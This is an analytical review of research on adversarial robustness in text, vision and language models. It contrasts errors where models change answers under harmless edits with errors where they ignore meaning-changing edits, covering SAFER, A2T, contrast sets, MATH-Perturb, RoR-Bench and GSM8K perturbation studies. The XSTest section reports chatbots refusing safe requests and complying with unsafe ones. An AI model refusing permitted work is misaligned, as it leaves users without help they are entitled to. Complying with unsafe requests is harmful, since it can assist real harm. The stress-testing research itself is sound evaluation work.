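Chen and colleagues also tried toxicity detection, using comments from Wikipedia discussions. They added or removed toxic words to change the true label. Adding them succeeded almost 100% of the time, so robust training could not have made the classifier noticeably more vulnerable, and they dropped the task. That makes sense in a study of tradeoffs, but it means their main results leave out the task on which an obstinate attack worked best.

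### Earlier tests of dialogue and reading systems

Niu and Bansal had tried antonyms and negations four years earlier on dialogue systems that gave technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. One score, out of 100, measured how well the technical verbs in a system's replies matched those in the real replies. For one system it was 5.94 on ordinary conversations, 6.06 with negations added and 5.85 with antonyms substituted. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Niu and Bansal concluded that the system was ignoring the changes in meaning. Machine-generated paraphrases, which shouldn't have mattered, lowered the score to 4.25.

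But the replies can change without changing the score, especially when few of the original replies matched the real ones. Niu and Bansal also used word embeddings to compare the system's replies before and after each edit. The similarity was 0.69 after negations and 0.71 after random swaps of neighbouring words, so the replies changed about as much when the meaning changed as when the word order did. The system seems to have missed the significance of "not", although its replies did change.

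In another experiment, two programs each had a private list and chatted to find the one entry on both. They succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced everything in the messages except the names of listed items with random words, the programs succeeded 95% of the time, so they were evidently using only the names. This isn't an obstinate error, because the correct entry hadn't changed.

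In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words instead of replacing them. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, as long as the prediction stays the same. They applied it to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. One passage describes how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

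The shortened SQuAD questions had 2.3 words on average. People scored 80.6 out of 100 on the original questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones. Most of the shortened questions are not obstinate examples, because a question like "did" has no correct answer. As with many of the metamers, the model should decline to answer. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model to be uncertain about shortened inputs. The shortened questions then averaged 5.0 words, and people scored 51.6 on them.

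In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) kept the questions closer to ordinary English by replacing words with others of the same type. They attacked a large version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, so the model could respond that there was no answer. An attack succeeded only if the model gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. For example, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack. It gave the same answer with slightly higher probability when "Fort Caroline" was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer".

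One version of the attack replaced names with other names of the same kind and succeeded on 54.7% of questions. Another replaced words with any others of the same part of speech and succeeded on up to 95%. Welbl and colleagues then read 100 successful examples from each version:

| Altered question | Replacing names | Replacing other words |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a different answer or has none | 84% | 51% |
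| Has the same answer as before | 5% | 15% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Contains a syntax error | 6% | 10% |

Multiplying each success rate by its share of valid examples gives 46% for names and 48% for other words. The second attack looks far more powerful until someone reads the examples, but both cause genuine errors on roughly half the questions. (The second figure is rougher, because the 95% is the highest rate across several search settings.)

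Training BERT on questions with replaced names, labelled as unanswerable, lowered the success rate of the name attack from 54.7% to 18.9%. This improvement may come partly from BERT predicting "no answer" more often. Accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0% to 80.7%, but the share of exactly correct answers on answerable questions fell from 70.1% to 66.1%.

The same kind of training also raised the model's score from 66.0 to 70.3 against Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Those attacks are fickle, so training against obstinate errors reduced some fickle errors as well.

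### Training on random synonyms

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a classifier trains only against fickle errors. They used SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which makes many copies of a sentence, replaces the words in each copy with randomly chosen near neighbours, and outputs the most common prediction across the copies. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, many of the possible copies stay the same because the two words share many neighbours.

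SAFER uses this overlap to certify predictions. For each word, it finds the smallest share of neighbours that the word has in common with any of its synonyms. It then multiplies these shares across all the words and subtracts the product from 1 to get *q*, the most that synonym swaps can change any class's share of the predictions. If the leading class is ahead by more than 2*q*, no combination of swaps can change the output.

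Suppose the leading class has 90% of the predictions and the other class has 10%, so the lead is 0.8. If the sentence has nine replaceable words with an overlap of 95% each, *q* is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 0.37, and the certificate holds. With ten such words, *q* is just over 0.40 and the certificate fails.

Ye and colleagues certified correct predictions for 87.35% of IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier. The TextFooler attack had reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on the same task to 20.1%. As with the certificates for digits, the guarantee covers the classifier's prediction but not whether the true label stays the same.

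SAFER also trains on randomly altered sentences with their original labels, to make the random copies easier to classify. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, this way for 15 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured attack success after each epoch instead of computing certificates. The table also includes A2T, an ordinary adversarial training method.

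| Task and model | Synonyms: ordinary training | Synonyms: A2T | Synonyms: SAFER | Antonyms: ordinary training | Antonyms: A2T | Antonyms: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

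SAFER made the synonym attack much less successful in all four cases and the antonym attack 5 to 11 percentage points more successful. The figures for ordinary training and SAFER are averages of three runs, and the increases are larger than the variation between runs. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, except for RoBERTa on MNLI, where it fell from 87.7% to 86.2%.

In two smaller comparisons with BERT, the antonym attack's success rate again rose, but not in proportion to the protection gained against the synonym attack. On SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, the synonym attack's success rate fell by 23 points and the antonym attack's rose by 2. On MRPC, another paraphrase dataset, the synonym attack's success rate fell by 5 points and the antonym attack's rose by 9.

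Training in smaller batches strengthened both effects on MNLI and QQP. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may overfit to the altered sentences. But they compared each epoch of SAFER with a fixed baseline, so it's hard to separate the effect of the synonyms from that of longer training.

They attribute the tradeoff to distance-oracle misalignment, but this doesn't fully explain it. SAFER trains the classifier to ignore synonym swaps, and a good synonym list contains no antonyms. The training therefore shouldn't cover the antonym edits, much as small training budgets didn't cover the larger changes to digits. Perhaps a classifier that sees random replacements throughout training learns to depend less on any single word, which would also make it less likely to change its prediction when one word reverses the meaning.

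### Where the tradeoff is weak or absent

The results for A2T, an adversarial training method, are much less clear. Early attempts at adversarial training on text had mixed success. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that evolves altered sentences over several generations, and reports that training against it produced no robustness. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T to make such training practical. Like TextFooler, A2T replaces important words with neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding, but it ranks the words using gradients instead of deleting them one at a time, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller network. A2T took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 288 for TextFooler. Before each adversarial epoch, it generates new adversarial examples, by default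 for 20% of the training set, and trains on them together with the original examples.

On MNLI, A2T changed the antonym attack's success rate by only about 1 point for either model. On QQP, the rate rose by 2 points for RoBERTa but fell by 9 for BERT, from 44.9% to 36.3%. So A2T made BERT less vulnerable to both attacks on QQP. Chen and colleagues describe A2T and SAFER as more vulnerable to obstinate examples, but for A2T this is clearly true only compared with Balanced Adversarial Training, their own method for reducing both errors.

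The A2T figures have no reported variation between runs, so the changes of 1 or 2 points may be noise. The 9-point fall is less likely to be noise, because the success rate for ordinary training varied by only about 1 point. A2T is a milder form of training than SAFER and gives less protection against synonyms, so the tradeoff may appear only when a classifier trains heavily on altered sentences. The results may also differ because A2T picks replacements that fool the classifier, while SAFER picks them at random. These experiments don't separate the two explanations.

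Results for negation were also mixed. As SAFER made synonym attacks less successful on QQP, the negation attack became more successful, but Chen and colleagues found no significant tradeoff on MNLI. The MNLI result is evidence against a general tendency to ignore changes in meaning, because negating the main verb of an entailed hypothesis should change its label at least as reliably as inserting an antonym.

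### How often synonyms change the label

TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although most readers would probably agree with the new prediction.

This example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the evolutionary attack from 2018. People rated their agreement that the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

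They then made TextFooler's filters stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between words to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but far fewer attacks succeeded:

| Dataset | Success with the original filters | Success with the stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
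| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Stricter filters also reject harmless edits, so invalid attacks don't account for the whole difference. An edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. For example, a review that calls a film "funny" instead of "moving" means something different but is still positive.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 participants judged whether short reviews were positive or negative. The reviews included unaltered ones and successful adversarial examples from nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones.

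The share varied widely between attacks. For four of them, including TextFooler at 85.9%, it was not significantly lower than for unaltered reviews. The two worst attacks, BAE and CLARE, scored 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Both choose replacements with a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from its context. In "the film was ___", "dull" fits as well as "great", so a replacement can reverse the sentiment. People who gave a different label may have seen the opposite sentiment or found the text unclear and guessed.

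The number of replaced words did not affect how often people gave the original label. A budget on changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether the label stays the same, as ℓ2 distance was for photographs. People suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews and 21.4% of the originals. As with photographs, though, noticeable editing doesn't mean that the label changed.

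TextFooler did well in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study and poorly in Morris and colleagues' because keeping a review positive or negative is much easier than preserving its exact meaning. When Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked whether the edits preserved the meaning, TextFooler averaged only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4.

This difference matters for the tradeoff experiment because the labels in MNLI and QQP depend on exact meaning. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because a single antonym can change the relationship between two sentences, but an imperfect synonym can change it too. They required a similarity of at least 0.8 between words, stricter than TextFooler's 0.7 but looser than the 0.9 that Morris and colleagues used. Some of their successful synonym attacks probably changed the true label, so the classifier's new prediction may have been correct in those cases.

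Bad synonyms could also cause part of the tradeoff, because SAFER trains on them with the original labels. In Ye and colleagues' version, the replacements for a word can include up to 100 others linked to it by a chain of synonyms, so a replacement may differ in meaning from the original word even if each word in the chain is close in meaning to the next.

### How often antonyms leave the label alone

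Chen and colleagues did not have people check their antonym edits. They say that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but give an example in which the label stays the same. In that example, the premise is that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, and the hypothesis is that we should do something outdoors. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but it still entails the hypothesis. The attack here counts a classifier's correct, unchanged prediction as an error.

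Contradictions are probably a bigger problem. A hypothesis is false if any part of it is false, so changing another part doesn't make it true. If the premise is that a shop is closed today, both "the shop is open and busy" and "the shop is open and quiet" contradict it. Chen and colleagues excluded neutral pairs from the MNLI attack, but not contradictions.

Errors like these could affect both the success rates and the comparison between training methods. Suppose 30% of the antonym edits on MNLI don't change the correct label. If SAFER made BERT keep its correct prediction on an extra 20% of those edits, the attack's success rate would rise by 6 points, which is about the increase observed. BERT would have become less fickle without making any new obstinate errors. SAFER probably made BERT keep more predictions whether or not the edit changed the label, so some of the increase likely reflects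 new obstinate errors, but how much is uncertain.

The evidence that heavy training on synonyms can make a classifier more obstinate is better for duplicate questions (QQP) than for entailment, because reversing an important word in one of two duplicate questions usually means they are no longer duplicates. On QQP, SAFER increased antonym success by more than 5 points for both models, and negation showed a tradeoff too. A2T's result for BERT on the same task shows that a classifier can gain some protection against synonyms without becoming more obstinate.

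A fairly small human study could settle much of the remaining doubt. People would need to label only the antonym edits on which the SAFER classifier and the ordinary one gave different predictions, since the others don't affect the difference between their success rates. Researchers could also use edits that people wrote and labelled themselves, as in contrast sets.

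## Minimally edited test pairs, from contrast sets to large models

People can change the label of a text in ways that no list of antonyms covers. To turn a positive film review negative, someone can put scare quotes around "realistic" or lower the star rating. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make edits like these. Each worker received a text and a new label, and had to edit the text to fit the label while keeping it coherent and changing no more than necessary. The edited texts are called *counterfactual* because each shows what the author might have written if the label had been different.

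The researchers sampled 2,500 IMDB reviews, gave each to two workers and inspected every rewritten version, rejecting about 2%. For SNLI, they had three other workers check each new label. One SNLI premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children. The hypothesis "The lady has three children" contradicts this premise, but changing "three" to "many" makes the hypothesis follow from it.

An LSTM, a type of network that was common before BERT, was trained on the original reviews and scored 79.3% on original test reviews and 55.7% on the rewritten ones. With only two labels, a classifier that is right about the original and wrong about the rewritten version has made an obstinate error, so at least 23.6% of the pairs produced one. A network trained on the rewritten reviews scored 89.1% on rewritten reviews and 62.5% on originals, so the rewritten reviews weren't simply harder. Each network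 had apparently learned clues that were reliable only in its own training data, such as the film's genre. BERT did better on the reviews, but its accuracy on SNLI fell by more than 30 points when the premise had changed.

Two workers who edited the same review usually changed different words, with an average overlap of about 25%. A review can therefore be edited in many ways that change its label, and a test pair contains only one of them.

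Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset builders should also edit their test examples by hand. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly altered versions of one example, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. Two versions with different answers form a *contrast pair*. In one example, the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The sentence says that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats in the sentence makes it false, and so does replacing a photograph with a similar one.

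Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and a person could often write about 1,000 examples in a week. The best models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. They also measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, which is much stricter than accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time, independently for each example, gets every example right in only 41% of sets of four. A low consistency score alone therefore doesn't show that a model has trouble with the edits.

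They recommended writing the edits by hand because a program that can reliably change the correct answer usually has to be able to do the task already. The antonym attacks avoided this requirement by assuming that the label changed. People writing edits by hand, however, tend to make simple changes when asked to change very little. To address this, Howard, Singer and colleagues (*NeuroCounterfactuals*, 2022) had a language model write looser, more varied rewrites.

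### Problems that need a different method

Researchers have since used contrast pairs to test whether large language models solve a problem or only recognize it. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two edited versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. A *simple* edit changes the answer but not the method, usually by changing a number. A *hard* edit also makes the original method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a second annotator checked each answer. The team then rechecked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the annotators'.

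In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the presenters have an order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, and when they do, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12, which is an obstinate error. It was wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of those wrong answers came from this mistake.

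These are the scores that Huang and colleagues reported in February 2025 for some of the 18 models they tested:

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

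Both kinds of edit change the correct answer, so a model that had only memorized answers would fail on both. o1-mini's 95% on the simple edits rules that out. It could still have memorized methods, which would explain a drop on the hard edits alone, but the drop could also come from the hard versions being more difficult, as they are meant to be. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorization, meaning that the model kept the old assumptions or applied the old method without checking that it still worked. o1-mini failed 21.5% of the hard versions, and 40% of that is about 9% of the hard versions. This rough estimate of the failures due to memorization is well below the 16-point drop in the table.

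### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar answers

A fairer test of obstinacy would make the edited problem no harder than the original. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a set of mostly elementary problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must work out when they will meet. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Seventeen annotators collected and edited the problems. One of six moderators then checked each pair for errors and ambiguity, and more moderators helped with borderline cases.

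The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the scores date from April 2025. The last column gives the scores when the prompt also included a statement that the problems contained no mistakes and an instruction to follow the literal wording.

| Model | Original problems | Edited problems | Edited, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
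| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The original scores are high partly because the annotators chose problems that leading models could solve. Even so, the drops are far larger than on MATH-Perturb, and the edited problems require very little mathematics.

Yan and colleagues added the instruction because a model might reasonably take an odd condition for a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. The instruction narrowed the average gap across all the models only from 52 points to 47, so mistaking odd conditions for typing errors can't be the main explanation. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and made some models so strict that they questioned the definition of "fair" when asked whether a game was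 fair.

Another possible explanation is that 32 of the edited problems have no solution, and models rarely identify them as unsolvable. o1 did so only 13.75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1%. But leaving these problems out would raise o1's score on the edited problems only from about 30% to 34%, so it did badly on the solvable ones too.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to pictures. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, giving birds three and mammals five, and to add a stripe or curve to well-known shoe logos. They drew flags with one star or stripe too many or too few, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. People reviewed all the generated pictures and rejected any that were poor or debatable. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal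 have?"

Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted correctly in every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 2.1% for animals, 6.1% for logos, 9.3% for flags, 2.3% for game boards and 26.3% for chess pieces. Of the wrong answers about animals, 94% gave the usual number of legs, so nearly all of these errors were obstinate. This is more direct evidence of obstinacy than a drop in accuracy, which also includes other kinds of wrong answers.

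The average that Vo and colleagues emphasize, 17.05%, covers seven tasks and is harder to interpret. One task uses optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, and half of those pictures are unaltered, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy on the five counting tasks described above is only about 9%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 30.7% on all seven tasks but only 4.8% on counting animals' legs, which people can do almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

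### Safe requests that sound dangerous

A chatbot that decides whether to answer a request is in effect a classifier with two labels, "comply" and "refuse". In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). They made small edits to produce 200 unsafe requests, for example by replacing the process with a person. The researchers labelled each request as safe or unsafe when they wrote it. Three of them also read the models' responses, and two people judged each response.

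These results are for models from 2023. A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's request. A partial refusal combines a refusal with an answer.

| Model | Safe requests: full refusal | Safe requests: partial refusal | Unsafe requests: full refusal | Unsafe requests: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
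| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused every unsafe request at least in part, so each safe request it fully refused is an obstinate error if we start from the unsafe version. Mistral 7B without a system prompt made the opposite mistake. It answered 64% of the unsafe requests in full, as well as nearly all the safe ones, and these errors are obstinate if we start from the safe version. Mistral's safety prompt reduced the second kind of error and increased the first, so a developer can trade one for the other without making the chatbot any better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. GPT-4 did well on both safe and unsafe requests, so this trade-off is avoidable.

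Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to overreliance on certain words. Llama 2 refused to say where to buy a can of coke, presumably because "coke" can also mean cocaine. But it also refused requests about violence in video games after correctly identifying that they were about games, the detail that made them safe.

### Edits that should make no difference

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested language models for fickle errors with 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They either replaced the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted how often a model solved the original but failed the edited version:

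| Model | Changed names | Changed number formats | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such trivial edits. Grading could explain part of the effect of number formats. For instance, a model given "5 dollars" may be more likely to write "18 dollars" than "18", and the grading program may treat the two answers differently. The rates also leave out problems that a model answered incorrectly before the edit and correctly after it, so they overstate the loss of accuracy.

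In an April 2026 study, Han and colleagues also copied each model's internal activity from the original problem into its processing of the edited problem, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama 3, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. Similar fickle errors can therefore have different causes inside the network.

All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Stronger ones did much better in a study from August 2026, Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). It starts from 100 GSM8K problems and has 4,084 tests with edits that should leave the answer alone, including paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. Another 389 tests make the question unanswerable, so that the right response is to say so. The main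 score weights each test by how much of the text changed:

stability = Σ (correctness × change) / Σ change

A test in which 40% of the text changed therefore counts four times as much as one in which 10% changed. o4-mini solved 98% of the unedited problems, and its stability was between 0.965 and 0.990 for every kind of harmless edit except conflicting instructions, where it was 0.871. GPT-4o mini was more fickle. It solved 89% of the unedited problems, but its stability was 0.648 when the edit added long, unnecessary background.

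The four models recognized 92–95% of questions with missing information as unanswerable. But when a question had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini objected only 7–8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still usually objected when information was missing. Some of these "failures" are also debatable, since a reader told that a man is 300 years old may reasonably accept the premise and work out his age in ten years.

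Phi-4-mini, the weakest model at solving the problems, objected to 47% of the impossible premises. So the ranking on harmless edits doesn't predict the ranking on impossible premises, but four models are too few to show a tradeoff. The study also relies on language models to check the edits and grade responses to unanswerable questions, and Golsefid recommends comparing a sample of their judgements with human ones.

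This matters because, as with synonym swaps, supposedly harmless edits don't always preserve the meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, an October 2026 paper about a program that makes 68 kinds of edits, had Llama 3.3 70B compare texts before and after. For the edits meant to be natural and harmless, it judged the meaning to be the same 67% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for changes to layout and to conventions such as date formats, and 74% for changes to words, such as typing errors and synonyms. (Some of the lowest rates came from edits that add a persona or an emotional appeal, where it's unclear what "the same meaning" would be.)

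As with the vulnerability detectors, average accuracy can hide fickle errors. When Tran replaced words with ones that people often confuse, each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, even though about 50 answers per model changed.

### Whether the test pairs are adversarial examples

Gardner and colleagues call contrast sets "almost the methodological opposite" of adversarial examples, by which they mean fickle ones. They wrote their edits without consulting a model, so that the test wouldn't favour or penalize any particular model.

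But a pair can meet the definition of an obstinate example whoever made the edit, even if nobody searched for one that fools the model. Tramèr and colleagues didn't use the classifiers to construct their attack on handwritten digits either. Goodfellow's broader definition requires an intention to cause an error. RoR-Bench fits it fairly well, because its annotators wrote edits to catch models reciting familiar solutions. Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets don't, because they were meant to cover the skills that each dataset tests.

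A test pair contains only one edit, while an attacker can keep trying others until one works. Suppose each possible edit to a problem fools a model 20% of the time, independently of the others. A test with one edit per problem gives a failure rate of 20%, but an attacker who can try ten edits per problem succeeds on 89% of them. A good score on contrast pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who searches for its mistakes. Gardner and colleagues similarly say that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there isn't one.

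### Memorization or inattention

A model might give the familiar answer because it memorized that answer or because it missed the edit. These explanations lead to different predictions, but they are compatible, since a model is most likely to give a memorized answer when it misses the detail that makes the answer wrong.

Some weaker models clearly relied partly on memorization. MATH is split into training problems and test problems, and MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original training problems that Huang and colleagues used but only 5% of the test problems. After a simple edit, it solved only 7% of the training problems. The hard edits lowered o1-mini's score by similar amounts on both sets, 15 points on training problems and 17 on test problems, so if it relied on memory, it had probably memorized general methods rather than particular problems.

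The pictures also provide evidence of memorization. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognize, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered it from 17% to 13%. Both results make sense if the models give the familiar answer when they recognize a familiar object.

Vo and colleagues examined whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, disregards visual details. Its vision encoder converts a picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers to produce an answer. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output told four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The whole model was right 50% of the time and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorized knowledge.

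This is plausible, but the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing, since the five-legged pictures were presumably edited and the four-legged ones weren't. Plain drawings of four or five rectangles avoid this problem, and the classifier was right on 99% of them. But the whole model was right on only 66%. Rectangles have no familiar number that could override the evidence in the picture, so some of the model's errors come from difficulty with counting.

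Hints helped one larger model, GPT-4.1, much more than another, o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed both models examples of a normal and an abnormal animal, and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it could often count the legs when given the hint. o4-mini gave the memorized, usual number in only 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but most of its new answers were also wrong, and its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%.

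Memorization also can't explain the errors on one of the seven tasks. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of shapes per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked how many shapes that cell contained. No model could have seen these grids before, yet accuracy was only 22%, and 56% of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. Evidently, a pattern within the picture itself can cause obstinate errors.

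For text problems, an experimenter could help separate the explanations by asking which way the two cars are driving before asking when they will meet. If the answer is "towards each other", the model has missed the edit. If the answer is "away from each other" and the model still calculates a meeting time, it has read the condition correctly but failed to use it, as Llama 2 did with the video games.

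## Training methods aimed at both errors

Adversarial training is easy to automate because every attacked input keeps its original label. To train against obstinate errors, researchers also need inputs whose true label has changed, and usually the new label itself. Some methods avoid this problem by using only changes that are known to be harmless. Others rely on people to supply the new label, assume from a word list that the label has changed, or treat the network's own prediction as the true label. Using the network's prediction takes little effort, but a network that makes obstinate errors is unreliable at detecting when a label has changed.

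### Hiding the label from a second classifier

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network in 2018 that encoded each digit both in its class scores and in the unused remainder of its final code. Their *independence cross-entropy* loss is meant to remove information about the digit from the remainder.

During training, a second classifier tries to read the digit from the remainder, and the network learns to prevent it. For an image with label *y*, the loss is

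*L* = −log *p*(*y* | scores) + log *q*(*y* | remainder)

Here *p* is the probability the scores give the correct digit, and *q* is the probability the second classifier gives it. The network adjusts its parameters to lower *L*, while the second classifier adjusts its own to raise *L*. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term is −0.11 when *q* is 0.9 and −2.30 when *q* is 0.1, so making the remainder less informative lowers *L*. Jacobsen and colleagues add a further term that favors remainders whose numbers look like independent draws from normal distributions. This makes training more stable and helps separate the remainder from the scores.

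They support the loss with a theorem about *mutual information*, which measures how much a code reduces one's uncertainty about the label. The theorem has three assumptions:

- In the training data, the remainder contains no information about the label.
- Altering the images doesn't make the remainder more informative.
- In the altered images, knowing the remainder doesn't make the scores more informative about the label.

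According to the theorem, the scores of the altered images contain as much information about the label as the original images did. The proof shows only that the scores contain all the label information left in the *altered* images. If someone blanked out every image, all three assumptions would hold, but the scores would contain no information about the label. The weaker result is still useful, since no classifier can recover a label that the image no longer shows. But informative scores don't guarantee accuracy. If every altered 3 scored highest as a 5 and every altered 5 scored highest as a 3, the scores would distinguish the two digits perfectly, but the classifier would always get them wrong.

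On MNIST, the new loss left the network's error rate almost unchanged, at 0.38% instead of 0.39%. The error rate of a classifier trained on the remainder rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information. However, guessing would give an error rate of about 90%, so the classifier could still identify the digit from the remainder about 72% of the time, and the theorem's first assumption doesn't hold. Sample images suggest that the loss helped anyway, since replacing the remainder now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

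They also tested the loss on MNIST images with an added clue that gave away the label during training. In one version, the clue was a single pixel whose position on the left border encoded the digit, and the test images didn't have it. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test images had random textures. These are the error rates on the test images:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomized |
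|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper claims improvements of up to 38%, but that figure comes from comparing a network trained with the new loss to a different network. When the network is the same, the improvements are 22 and 14 percentage points.

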